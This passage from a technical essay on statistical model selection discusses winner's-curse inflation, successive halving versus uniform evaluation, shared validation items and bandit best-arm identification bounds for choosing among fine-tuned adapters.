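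Hu and Tang also tested MIPROv2, an optimizer that is closer to choosing among adapters because it searches a largely fixed pool of instructions. On TREC, a question-classification task, the instructions it chose with 256 validation items raised held-out accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 5.8 points for those it chose with 16. The small validation set led to a worse choice as well as an inflated score. On Banking77, a set of customers' banking queries, the reported gain from the 16-item runs was 5 points, but the chosen instructions were 1.6 points worse than the starting ones.

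When candidates are nearly tied, noise can inflate the winner's score without making the choice much worse. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined an optimizer that picks the best of 5 to 17 prompts for detecting toxic text in several languages. The winning score was too high, but the estimated shortfall from picking the wrong prompt was −0.1 points, and the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 1.1 points. The prompts were practically equivalent, so picking the wrong one made little difference. The test covered one benchmark and one model.

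Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define score inflation and bad choices separately. "Meta-overfitting" is the difference between the chosen configuration's validation error and its true error. "Overtuning" means that the search replaced an earlier leader with a configuration that had a lower validation error but a higher true error. They measure overtuning as a share of the improvement the search had achieved, so a value of 1 means that the whole improvement was lost.

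Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published tuning runs and found no overtuning in about 60% of them and an overtuning value above 1 in about 10%. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved on the first configuration. One collection of runs showed almost no overtuning, while two others showed some in more than half of their runs. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits of the data, reduced both overtuning and the shortfall. Most of this evidence comes from choosing among settings for conventional machine-learning models rather than among fine-tuned models, but in both cases the candidate with the lowest validation error is selected.

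A dispute about Chatbot Arena shows how easily luck can be mistaken for a real improvement. The site ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies had tested several private variants there and published only the best, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Its researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also simulated picking the best of many variants, and reported a gain of 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another.

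Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two copies' error margins overlapped. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with sampling noise. The objection is sound, because the purpose of testing several variants is to find a better one, and only the part of the gain that disappears on new votes is inflation. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is still noise, since they cannot differ in quality. Arena also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

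### Scores after successive halving

Under uniform evaluation, each adapter's average is unbiased until someone picks out the highest. Successive halving adds a second distortion, because an adapter's early scores determine how many items it gets. In *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas prove three results about the direction of the errors:

- Before anyone knows which adapter will win, the expected average of every adapter is at or below its true score.
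- In the runs where an adapter loses, its average is too low.
- In the runs where it wins, its average is too high.

The proof compares two runs that are identical except for one answer. If that answer changes from wrong to right, the adapter survives at least as long, so it answers at least as many items. Right answers therefore tend to be averaged over many items, where each counts for less. A streak of wrong answers can end the testing and leave the adapter with a low average over few items.

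If 64 adapters all have a true score of 70%, then after the standard first round of 16 items, the lower half averages about 61% and the upper half about 79%. The 32 eliminated adapters keep their average of 61%. The survivors answer 33 more items at their true rate of 70%, which brings their pooled average down to about 73%. The recorded scores of all 64 adapters then average 67%, three points below their true score.

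A results table from successive halving thus exaggerates the difference between survivors and eliminated adapters. The early scores are biased estimates of quality, which matters to anyone who later wants a backup or wants to know how well a training recipe did. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas prove that the direction of the bias is the same whatever the true scores are, but its size depends on those scores and on the schedule. The bias is largest when a cut comes after few validation items and the adapters have similar true scores.

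Successive halving can inflate the winner's score less than uniform evaluation does, because it scores the winner on more items. The winner's pooled average over 200 items cannot exceed the highest average that any of the 64 adapters would have reached on 200 items. If the adapters are equally good and their errors are independent, that maximum is on average about 7.6 points above the true score, compared with 10.7 points for uniform evaluation on 100 items.

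### Testing the winner again

A separate test set removes the inflation, because luck on the validation items does not carry over to new ones. The fresh average has only the ordinary standard error. The number of fresh items depends on the precision wanted. For a margin of w on either side, at the usual 95% level,

m = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w².

At a true score of 70% this gives:

| Margin | Fresh items |
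|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 |
| ±5 points | 323 |
| ±3 points | 897 |
| ±2 points | 2,017 |
| ±1 point | 8,068 |

Testing a single adapter adds few evaluation calls. If it scores about 70%, a margin of error of 5 points requires 323 calls, about 5% of the 6,400 used for selection. The labels are harder to obtain, because 323 items is more than the whole validation set. With a test set of 50 items, the size Dhasade and colleagues used for each task, the margin is nearly 13 points.

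Setting aside 50 of the existing 200 items for testing would give a better estimate of the winner's score, but it would leave only 150 for selection and make the final comparison between the leading adapters less reliable. This is worth doing if somebody needs to know how good the winner is, for example to decide whether it is fit for use at all. If one of the 64 adapters will be used in any case, all 200 items can be used to choose it, and its validation score should then be reported with a warning that it is probably too high.

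The useful figure is often the winner's advantage over the model already in service. Both models then need to answer fresh items, because the old model's score has not gone through the same selection. Estimating the difference between a 70% model and a 65% one to within 5 points takes about 670 items per model if the errors are independent, and usually fewer if both models answer the same items. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on only 64 fresh items, which removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that gains of only a few points would require a few hundred items.

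The fresh set gives an unbiased score only if it is not also used to choose the winner. Testing the top two adapters on it and reporting the better score reintroduces a milder winner's curse. If the two adapters were equally good and each scored on 323 independent items, the inflation would be about 1.4 points.

If no more labels are available, a correction like that of Xu and colleagues is better than the raw score. They warn that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when the differences between models are about as large as the noise.

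The old validation items are still of some use after the choice. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) considers a team that later updates the winning model and wants to test the update on the same items. The old winner's score is inflated, which makes the new version look worse by comparison. Under the paper's conditions, which include fixing the possible updates without using those items, the test approves useless updates no more often than its stated error rate allows. But it also misses more of the real improvements.

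## Why give every candidate the same items?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that adapters' errors are independent, as if each adapter answered its own random items. If all the adapters answer the same items, an unlucky draw of hard items lowers every score instead of just one, so it distorts the ranking less.

### How item difficulty cancels

Wang explains the benefit with exams. If one model scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same ten-point difference is stronger evidence that the first model is better if both models took the same exam.

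In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) writes each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question, and noise. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same question removes the overall average and the question's effect, leaving the difference between the models plus noise.

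For adapters A and B, tested on the same m random items,

variance of the difference between their averages = (var A + var B − 2 cov) / m.

Here var A and var B are the variances of the two adapters' scores on a single item, and cov is the covariance of those scores, which is positive if the adapters tend to get the same items right. If each adapter answers its own separately drawn items, the covariance term disappears and the variance is (var A + var B) / m.

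Suppose A has a true score of 72% and B has 68%, and their answers to a random item fall out like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 60% | 12% | 72% |
| A wrong | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Total | 68% | 32% | 100% |

The variances are 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 for A and 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176 for B, and the covariance is 0.60 − 0.72 × 0.68 = 0.1104. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.1984 / m with shared items and 0.4192 / m with separate items. For the 4-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 2 points. That requires 0.1984 / 0.02² = 496 shared items, or 1,048 separate items for each adapter, which is 2,096 labelled items in all.

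Testing the two adapters on the same 200 validation items lowers the standard error of the difference between their scores from 4.6 points to 3.1, and the chance of ranking them in the wrong order from about 19% to 10%.

The saving depends on how often the adapters disagree. With the same true scores of 72% and 68%, the possibilities range widely:

| Relationship between the adapters | Items on which they disagree | Shared items needed |
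|---|---|---|
| A is right wherever B is | 4% | 96 |
| The example above | 20% | 496 |
| Their errors are unrelated | 42% | 1,048 |
| Their errors overlap as little as possible | 60% | 1,496 |

Giving two adapters the same items makes the comparison worse only if each tends to fail where the other succeeds, which is unusual for language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance from sharing items "free", because even unrelated models are likely to agree to some extent on which questions are hard.

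The idea is older than language models. Researchers who compare simulated systems expose each one to the same random events, a technique called common random numbers. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) treats the technique's advantage as well known when outcomes are positively correlated. *Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" Procedures for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2024) reports that, with many candidates, stronger correlation tends to make good alternatives more likely to be selected and poor ones less likely.

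### How much sharing saves on real benchmarks

Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the difference between two models' scores on shared questions had about the same variance as one model's score. The two-by-two example fits this pattern, with a variance of 0.1984 for the difference and 0.2016 for A alone. Using separate questions would about double the variance of the difference, so sharing questions typically saves about half the calls for the same precision.

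Sharing items does not cancel the randomness in the models' answers, which causes much of the remaining noise. Wang put the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval at 11 points. A paired test, which compares the models question by question, lowers it to 8, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Pairing the models' scores on each question lowered the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, roughly as much as 50% more questions would have. But it hardly changed the conclusions: five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, and only three still did after a correction for making 15 comparisons at once. Sharing items makes each comparison more precise, but comparing many candidates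 still requires such a correction.

### Correlated sequential halving

Baharav and Tse designed a version of successive halving in which candidates share samples, and proved a guarantee for it. They use it to find a dataset's medoid, its most central point. Each point is a candidate, each reference point it is measured against is an item, and computing one distance is a call. If one candidate is measured against a reference point at the edge of the dataset and another against a central one, the first looks worse than it is. Measuring both against the same reference point avoids this.

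Given n points and a budget of T distance computations, the algorithm runs standard halving with the cap described earlier and at least one reference point per round. Its main change is to draw one random set of reference points each round, without repeats, and measure every surviving point against all of them.

The analysis depends on a factor ρ (rho) for each rival. If σ measures the spread of the distance between two random points, then ρσ measures the spread of the difference between the rival's and the medoid's distances to the same reference point. A small ρ means the two distances rise and fall together. The number of reference points needed to tell the rival from the medoid is proportional to ρ², so a ρ of 0.1 cuts it by a factor of roughly 100.

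To state the theorem, let Δ be the rival's gap, and sort the rivals by Δ / ρ, smallest first. Number them from 2, since the medoid is number 1. The difficulty of the problem is

H = the largest value of i × ρᵢ² / Δᵢ²,

and if T is at least n × log₂ n, the probability of returning the wrong point is at most

3 log₂ n × exp(−T / (16 × H × σ² × log₂ n)).

The proof first bounds the chance that a single rival looks better than the medoid after t shared reference points. By Hoeffding's inequality, this chance is at most exp(−tΔ² / (2ρ²σ²)). The medoid is eliminated only if at least half of the survivors look better. Baharav and Tse set aside the quarter of the survivors that are hardest to tell from the medoid. For the medoid to be eliminated, at least a third of the rest must then look better, which is unlikely because each has only a small chance of it. Adding up the risk of elimination over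 the rounds gives the theorem.

Without the ρ², the formula for H gives the usual difficulty measure for successive halving. Including ρ reduced the measured difficulty by a factor of 6.6 on a dataset of gene activity in 20,000 cells, and by a factor of 4.8 on images of handwritten zeros. Rivals with small gaps tended to have a small ρ, so sharing items helped most in the hardest comparisons.

The experiments compared the algorithm with two others. Med-dit chooses one point at a time using confidence bounds and draws a separate reference point for each measurement. RAND measures every point against one random subset. The table gives the average number of distances computed per point, with the error rate in brackets where there were errors:

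| Dataset | Correlated halving | Med-dit | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity, 20,000 cells | 2.4 | 121 (2.1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Gene activity, 109,140 cells | 2.1 | 420 | 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Netflix ratings, 20,000 users | 15.0 | 85.8 | 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Netflix ratings, 100,000 users | 18.5 | 90.5 (6%) | 1,000 (3.6%) |
| Handwritten zeros, 6,424 images | 47.9 | 91.2 (0.1%) | 1,000 (65.2%) |

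On the larger set of cells, correlated halving took about a minute and Med-dit took over an hour and a half. The figures for halving are somewhat favourable, because Baharav and Tse tried various budgets and reported the smallest one above which 1,000 trials produced no errors. A user with a new dataset would not know that budget. Baharav and Tse suggest doubling the budget until two runs in a row return the same point. The gene-activity runs also computed far fewer distances per point than the theorem's minimum, which is about 14 for 20,000 points, so the guarantee does not cover them.

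Adapters should gain much less from shared items. If we take ρ as a ratio of standard deviations, it is about 0.97 in the two-by-two example and about 1.41 for separate items. For two of the rivals in the gene data, it was 0.11 and 0.25. Right-or-wrong scores on 200 items are also much coarser than distances to thousands of points. With 64 adapters, 6,400 calls, a ρ of 1 and every rival 5 points behind, the theorem's upper bound on the error probability is above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

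### Confidence bounds and shared items

Med-dit is an upper-confidence-bound method. Such methods keep an interval around each candidate's score and give the next call to the candidate that could still plausibly be the best. One adapter may therefore have answered 40 items when another has answered only 15. Even if all the adapters take the items in the same order, these two share only 15 items, and the first adapter's other 25 answers have no matching answers to cancel against.

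The intervals are a further obstacle because each one has to allow for the chance that an adapter's items were unusually easy or hard, even though this effect largely cancels when two adapters are compared on the same items. To benefit from shared items, the method would need a separate interval for the difference between each pair of adapters, and 64 adapters form 2,016 pairs. The width of each interval would depend on how many items the pair had in common and how strongly their scores were correlated. Baharav and Tse consider it unreasonable to assume that anyone knows these correlations beforehand. Successive halving does not need them because it only ranks averages over the same items, and the effect of easy or hard items largely cancels when one average is subtracted from another.

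Testing all the survivors on the same items is therefore not enough if the decision rule doesn't use the pairing. In their races, Maron and Moore tested every model on the same points but computed a separate interval for each.

A confidence-bound method can use correlations between arms if someone supplies information about them. Gupta, Joshi and Yağan (2021), in *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a method that takes upper bounds on one arm's expected reward, given a reward from another. If the bounds are tight, the method can rule out many arms with few pulls. Nobody is likely to have such bounds for a collection of undocumented adapters.

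### Uniform evaluation can share items too

Uniform evaluation can also use pairing, by giving all 64 adapters the same 100 items, and it gains at least as much from this as successive halving does. In the earlier case of one adapter at 70% and 63 at 65%, suppose that the errors of any two adapters have a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.53 in the two-by-two example. Pairing then raises the best adapter's chance of finishing first in a uniform evaluation from about 11% to 21%, and its chance of surviving the first cut of standard halving from about 67% to 73%.

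If a study uses shared items for successive halving and separate items for uniform evaluation, researchers cannot separate the effect of early elimination from the effect of sharing items. A fair comparison uses shared items for both procedures or for neither. Testing all four combinations would measure each effect, and it requires no extra calls if the researchers already have a full table of answers to replay.

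In the medoid experiments, correlated halving and Med-dit differ both in how they choose candidates and in whether they share reference points, so the gap between their results reflects both. RAND is the fairer comparison for halving because it also uses shared reference points, but evaluates all candidates uniformly. On the handwritten zeros, halving made no errors with 48 distances per image, while RAND was wrong 65% of the time with 1,000.

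Studies of fine-tuned models are less clear on this point. Kahana and colleagues gave all surviving models the same queries in their version of halving. They say that ordinary halving draws queries separately for each model, but they describe uniform evaluation only as dividing the budget equally. Their version also removes a much larger share of the models in the first round, so its lead over uniform evaluation has more than one possible cause, although they did test it with and without shared queries. Dhasade and colleagues draw one subset per round for all the surviving adapters. They say that uniform selection tests each adapter on the same number of samples, but don't say whether the samples are the same.

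### When the shared items are unrepresentative

One disadvantage of giving every adapter the same items is that an unlucky draw can skew the scores of a whole group in the same direction, whereas an unlucky draw of separate items skews only one adapter's score.

Suppose that half of the 200 validation items are arithmetic and half are reading. One group of adapters scores 80% on arithmetic and 60% on reading, for a true score of 70%. Another group scores 62% on arithmetic and 74% on reading, for a true score of 68%. About a tenth of random draws of 16 items contain five or fewer arithmetic items. With five, the better group's expected score is 66% and the other group's is 70%, which puts every adapter in the better group at a disadvantage at the first cut. Choosing eight items of each kind removes this risk, but only if someone has labelled the items by kind.

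Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the same trade-off in the search for good training settings. Researchers usually divide the data into training and validation parts once and use that split for every configuration. Nagler and colleagues instead drew a new split for each configuration, and often found a better final model, especially when the alternative was a single fixed split. They describe the new splits as a hedge against a draw that makes all the configurations near the best one look bad. With separate draws, some of those configurations will probably be luckier, and the search needs only one of them.

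In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, new splits helped when many configurations were about equally good and their errors were only weakly correlated. They hurt when the errors were strongly correlated, because a shared draw then moves all the scores up or down together and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adapters on the same base model are probably closer to the second case, although adapters trained for very different purposes may not be.

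If each of the 64 adapters answered its own random 100 of the 200 items, any two would share half their items on average. This would preserve half of the covariance on average, in line with the formula that Nagler and colleagues derive. In the two-by-two example, the standard error of the difference would be 5.6 points, compared with 4.5 if both adapters answered the same 100 items and 6.5 if they shared none. Using the same 100 items leaves half of the labels unused but gives the most reliable comparison of the three. Finalists that go on to answer all 200 items share every item, so the choice doesn't arise for them.

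### Choosing informative items

In the two-by-two example, A and B answer 80% of the items equally well. Those items use calls without affecting which adapter scores higher. Choosing items on which candidates tend to differ could save many of these calls.

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave mostly the same items to programs that direct a language model's calls and tools. They tested the first ten programs on all 300 items and rated each item by 4p(1 − p), where p is the estimated share of programs that solve it, with a deduction for uncertainty about p. Before the deduction, an item that half the programs solve scores 1, and one that 90% solve scores 0.36. Each later program answered 60 items, 54 of them the same for every program. Replays of saved results ranked closely matched programs more reliably when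 the shared items were informative than when they were random.

Such items are not a fair sample of the task, however, so a program's plain average over them does not estimate its true score. It also cannot be compared with the average of a program that answered all 300. Luo and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each program's results on the items it had not answered. During the search, they scored each program by combining its actual results with these predictions.

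For the later rounds of the final selection, which used successive halving, they corrected the average directly:

corrected score = average on answered items + λ × (predicted average on all items − predicted average on answered items).

Suppose a candidate gets 50% on a hard selection of items, and the model predicts 52% on those items and 70% on the full set. With λ = 1, the corrected score is 50 + (70 − 52) = 68%. Luo and colleagues estimate λ from how well the predictions track the actual results, so poor predictions lead to a smaller correction. In the last round, they test the remaining candidates on every item, so the correction is zero and the final choice depends only on real answers.

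The ratings also depend on which candidates were used to produce them. If the first ten all fail an item, it gets a low rating, and a later candidate that can solve it may never get credit. With 64 adapters, testing the first ten on all 200 items would take 2,000 calls, or 31% of the budget. The other 54 could then answer about 81 items each instead of 100, so the chosen items would need to be clearly more informative than random ones to make up for the smaller number. Saved answers from earlier adapters for the same task would provide the ratings without using any of the budget.

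## When does theory favour successive halving?

Sharing items improves both procedures, so any theoretical advantage of successive halving must come from how it divides the budget. Theorists usually judge a procedure by its chance of missing the best candidate and by how fast that chance falls as the budget grows. Which procedure does better depends on the score profile, the pattern of gaps between the best candidate and the others. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume independent errors and an unlimited supply of items.

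### The guarantee for successive halving

Number the candidates from best to worst by true score, so that gap₂ belongs to the runner-up and gap_K to the weakest. The proof by Karnin and colleagues measures the difficulty of a profile by

H₂ = the largest value of i / gapᵢ², for i from 2 to K.

A single close rival makes H₂ large, and so does a crowd of rivals at a moderate distance. Successive halving misses the best candidate with probability at most

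3 log₂ K × exp(−B / (8 × H₂ × log₂ K)).

The proof considers one round at a time. Suppose the best candidate is still in the field. The cut removes it only if at least half of the field outscores it. Some candidates may be nearly as good, so the proof sets aside the strongest quarter and assumes that they all outscore the best. At least a third of the remaining three quarters must then also outscore the best candidate for it to be cut.

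Each of these weaker candidates has a gap of at least gapᵢ, where i = S/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one of them outscores the best on t items is at most exp(−t × gapᵢ² / 2). The expected share that does so is no larger than this. Markov's inequality then limits the chance that a third of them do so to three times that figure. In this round each candidate answers t = B / (S × log₂ K) items, and S = 4i, so the chance of losing the best candidate is at most

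3 × exp(−B × gapᵢ² / (8 × i × log₂ K)).

Replacing i / gapᵢ² by its largest value, H₂, gives a bound that holds in every round, and summing that bound over the log₂ K rounds gives the theorem. The surviving rivals tend to be closer to the best from one round to the next, but the argument works because each candidate also answers twice as many new items, which offsets the smaller gaps.

The bound is far too cautious to be a good planning tool. If all 63 rivals are 10 points behind, H₂ is 64 / 0.1² = 6,400. With 6,400 calls, the formula gives an upper limit of about 18 on a probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 1.8 million calls. The formula is more useful for showing how the required budget changes with the profile.

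### The error rate of uniform evaluation

Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, give the corresponding rate for uniform evaluation. If scores are normally distributed with variance σ², the chance of missing the best candidate eventually shrinks like

exp(−B × gap₂² / (4Kσ²)).

This follows from comparing the best candidate's average score with the runner-up's. Each candidate answers B/K items, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²K/B. The chance that a normal variable with this variance is gap₂ or more below its mean decreases at the rate shown. For right-or-wrong scores, σ² is at most 1/4.

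This rate depends only on the closest rival. Having 63 rivals at that distance instead of one multiplies the chance of error by up to 63 but doesn't change the exponent. The multiplier hardly matters at a very large budget, where the exponent dominates, but it matters a great deal at 6,400 calls.

Constants aside, uniform evaluation needs a budget proportional to K / gap₂², while the guarantee for successive halving needs one proportional to H₂ × log₂ K. H₂ is at most K / gap₂², a fact that Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023) use in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*. It is at least 2 / gap₂², the runner-up's own term. The ratio of the first budget to the second therefore lies between 1 / log₂ K and K / (2 log₂ K). For 64 candidates it runs from 0.17, which favours uniform evaluation, to 5.3, which favours halving. For 1,024 candidates it runs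 from 0.1 to 51, so the possible advantage of halving is larger when there are many candidates.

Lalitha and colleagues also extend halving to candidates whose scores differ in variance, by giving more items to the noisier ones. This would help little with adapters, because the variance of a right-or-wrong score only falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.16 at 80%. Giving adapters different numbers of items would also undermine the item-by-item comparison between them.

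### Three score profiles

The table applies the two formulas to 64 adapters. The figures are useful only relative to each other, since both leave out constants.

| Profile | Uniform: K / gap₂² | Halving: H₂ × log₂ K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder: 80%, 79.5%, 79% and so on down to 48.5% | 2,560,000 | 480,000 | 5.3 |
| Close leaders: one at 80%, three at 75%, sixty at 50% | 25,600 | 9,600 | 2.7 |
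| Equal rivals: one at 80%, sixty-three at 70% | 6,400 | 38,400 | 0.17 |

On the ladder, the runner-up determines both figures. If the ladder covers a fixed range of scores, adding candidates brings them closer together, so gap₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The budget for uniform evaluation then grows roughly as K³, and the budget for halving as K² log K. Doubling the number of candidates multiplies the uniform budget by about eight and the halving budget by a little over four.

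Despite this favourable ratio, the best model on the ladder is still hard to identify at a realistic budget. With 6,400 calls, the two finalists under the standard schedule answer 1,047 items each. If they are the top two rungs, half a point apart, the worse one scores higher about 39% of the time, though choosing it would lose only that half point.

Halving gains more in practice on the second profile. Uniform evaluation uses 6,000 of its 6,400 calls on the sixty weak adapters and tests each leader on only 100 items. Its chance of missing the best adapter is about 39% under a normal approximation. Standard halving almost never eliminates the best adapter in favour of a weak one, even on 16 items, and it uses about half of its calls on the four leaders. If it pools scores across rounds, it misses the best adapter only about 2% of the time.

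Reaching that last figure would take more test items than the example has. If testing stops at 200 items, the final comparison among the leading models picks the wrong one about 25% of the time. Halving still beats uniform evaluation, but the limit on items removes most of its advantage.

### When all the rivals are equally good

The third profile favours uniform evaluation in the table, but the table compares an upper bound for halving with a rate for uniform evaluation. A loose bound could be to blame. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, supply an exact result that settles the matter. Suppose the best of s candidates has the same gap to each of the others, and all of them answer m items. The chance that the best candidate has the lowest average then shrinks like

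exp(−m × ((s − 1) / s) × gap² / (2σ²)).

At the first cut, halving loses the best of K candidates if K/2 rivals outscore it. For any particular group of K/2 rivals, that is the event just described with s = K/2 + 1. The number of possible groups does not change the exponent. Each candidate has answered B / (K × log₂ K) items, so the exponent for losing the best at the first cut is

(B × gap² / (2Kσ²)) × K / ((K + 2) × log₂ K).

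The exponent for uniform evaluation is the same first factor times 1/2, so uniform evaluation has the better rate whenever log₂ K is larger than 2K / (K + 2). With two candidates the two sides are equal, because halving has a single round and is the same procedure as uniform evaluation. With four candidates the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.33. The right side never reaches 2, so uniform evaluation also has the better rate for every larger field. Later cuts can only add to halving's errors. For 64 candidates the second factor is 0.16 for halving and 0.5 for uniform evaluation, so halving eventually needs about three times as many calls for the same reliability.

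For 32 rivals to overtake the best adapter at once is less improbable than it may seem, because it can result from a single bad score. Most likely, the best adapter by chance scores almost as low as the rivals' average, which leaves about half of them above it. When only one rival has to win, the most likely way is for the best adapter to score too low by half the gap between them and the rival to score too high by the other half. Requiring 32 rivals instead of one therefore nearly doubles the exponent per item, but the first round of halving has only a sixth as many items as uniform evaluation.

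This conclusion can mislead anyone with an ordinary budget. With one adapter at 80%, 63 at 70% and 6,400 calls, uniform evaluation gives each adapter 100 items. The best adapter's average then has a standard error of 4.0 points and each rival's has one of 4.6. A normal approximation gives the best adapter a 44% chance of outscoring all 63 rivals. Its chances under standard halving are much better:

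| Cut | New items each | Chance that the best adapter survives the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 32 | 16 | 84% |
| 32 to 16 | 33 | 92% |
| 16 to 8 | 66 | 97% |
| 8 to 4 | 133 | 99.5% |
| 4 to 2 | 266 | 99.9% |
| 2 to 1 | 533 | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that each cut uses only that round's new scores, which makes the rounds independent. The chance of surviving all six is then the product of the chances for each round, about 74%. Even when simply summed, the losses after the first cut total less than 12 percentage points. An exact calculation with right-or-wrong scores and random tie-breaking changes the two main figures slightly, to just under 48% for uniform evaluation and about 82% for the first cut.

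Uniform evaluation matches halving at around 24,000 calls, when both identify the best adapter about 97% of the time. Its better rate therefore helps only once little error remains. The 200-item limit matters less here than on the second profile. Even a full table of 12,800 calls would identify the best adapter only about 78% of the time. Halving with the long first round described earlier comes close to that with half the calls, since its first cut eliminates the best adapter only about 3% of the time.

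### Schedules that beat uniform evaluation on every profile

As the budget grows, standard halving beats uniform evaluation on some profiles and loses to it on others. Imbens and colleagues proved that, with three or more candidates, some simple elimination schedules beat uniform evaluation on every profile. The theorem assumes normally distributed scores with equal variances and a unique best candidate. It compares the rates at which the expected shortfall shrinks, which are the same as the rates for the chance of a wrong choice.

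Their simplest schedule uses a share K / (2(K − 1)) of the budget to test all the candidates equally, drops the one with the lowest average, and divides the rest of the budget equally among the others. It then chooses the candidate with the highest average pooled over both stages. With 64 adapters, it drops one after testing each on about 51 items.

The figure of roughly half comes from the two kinds of accident described above. Uniform evaluation fails when the best candidate scores half the gap too low and one rival scores half the gap too high. To finish last among many candidates, the best candidate has to score almost the whole gap too low, and the probability of that shrinks with each added item at about twice the exponential rate. An early cut can therefore use a little over half as many items as uniform evaluation without being more likely to fail. The saved calls can be used to make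 the final comparison more reliable.

For schedules that drop several candidates at a time, the theorem's condition reduces to a simple rule. Before a cut that leaves m candidates, each candidate must have answered more than

((m + 1) / (2m)) × (B / K) items.

Here are the thresholds for 64 adapters and 6,400 calls, next to the two halving schedules:

| Candidates left after the cut | Items needed before the cut | Standard halving | Halving with a long first round |
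|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | more than 51.6 | 16 | 62 |
| 16 | more than 53.1 | 49 | 95 |
| 8 | more than 56.3 | 115 | 161 |
| 1 | more than 100 | 1,047 | 200 |

Standard halving with pooled scores belongs to the family of schedules that Imbens and colleagues study, but it fails the condition at the first two cuts. The equal-rivals profile proves that it sometimes loses to uniform evaluation, which failing a sufficient condition would not prove by itself. Successive rejects is also outside the winning group, and Imbens and colleagues note that uniform evaluation beats it on the same kind of profile.

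The schedule with the long first round passes at every cut, as do the three single-cut schedules considered earlier. The theorem covers what happens as the budget grows and the schedule grows in proportion, so it does not guarantee a better result from 6,400 calls and 200 items. It does rule out any profile on which these schedules would keep losing to uniform evaluation however large the budget became.

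Imbens and colleagues tested their method on data from a field experiment on charitable giving. In that experiment 98% of the people approached gave nothing, so the data are very far from normally distributed. They compared four options, and the schedule dropped one after two thirds of the budget. In 10,000 simulated runs per design, the schedule and uniform evaluation performed about equally well on small samples, but the schedule's errors fell faster on larger ones.

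### A better rate can mean a worse choice

Khair and Komiyama used a different standard to look for the best schedule. They kept the rules of successive rejects, which drops one candidate at a time, and changed only the number of items before each cut. They measured difficulty by H₁, the sum of 1 / gap² over all the rivals. A schedule's score is its error rate multiplied by H₁, on the profile where this product is smallest.

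With s candidates remaining, the best schedule by this standard gives each a cumulative number of items proportional to 2s / (s − 1)². It reaches at least 11/12 of the highest score any method could achieve, including methods that choose each call using the answers so far. The original successive rejects schedule falls to about a quarter of that highest score as the number of candidates grows.

For 64 adapters and 6,400 calls, the improved schedule drops the first adapter after 13 items instead of 24, and the last two adapters answer 1,517 items each instead of 747. Running every adapter on those first 13 items uses 13% of the budget, whereas the schedules of Imbens and colleagues use more than half of it before dropping an adapter.

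The two standards therefore lead to opposite choices for the first round. Imbens and colleagues require a schedule to beat uniform evaluation on every profile, including the one with equal rivals. Khair and Komiyama treat that profile as very difficult because many close rivals make H₁ large. They accept a slow rate there in return for faster rates elsewhere. When the rivals are equal, uniform evaluation's rate is about four times that of Khair and Komiyama's schedule.

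In simulations at fixed budgets, the improved schedule made fewer errors than the original on 10 of 12 problems, and the difference was statistically clear on nine. On a problem based on film ratings, the error rate fell from 24.9% to 18.3%. On another, with 40 candidates and 8,000 calls, it rose from 5.0% to 15.9%. In that problem, the improved schedule gave each candidate 27 observations before the first cut and 2,023 before the last, while the original gave 53 and 1,054. The extra observations at the end could not help once the best candidate had been cut.

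### Limits on every method

The factor log₂ K in halving's guarantee comes from dividing the budget among the rounds. A cleverer method might be expected to avoid it. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that a factor of this order is unavoidable for a method that does not know the difficulty of the profile in advance. For any method there is at least one profile on which the chance of a wrong choice is at least

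(1/6) × exp(−400 × B / (log K × H)),

where H is the same sum as H₁. The result covers scores between 0 and 1, and so includes right-or-wrong answers.

Their proof makes the task much easier by assuming that the K possible profiles are known, so the method only has to identify which one it faces. Each profile raises a different candidate above the rest, and the profiles differ in difficulty. A method that uses enough calls to recognise one profile has fewer left for the others. If the method were given the value of H, it could avoid the extra factor.

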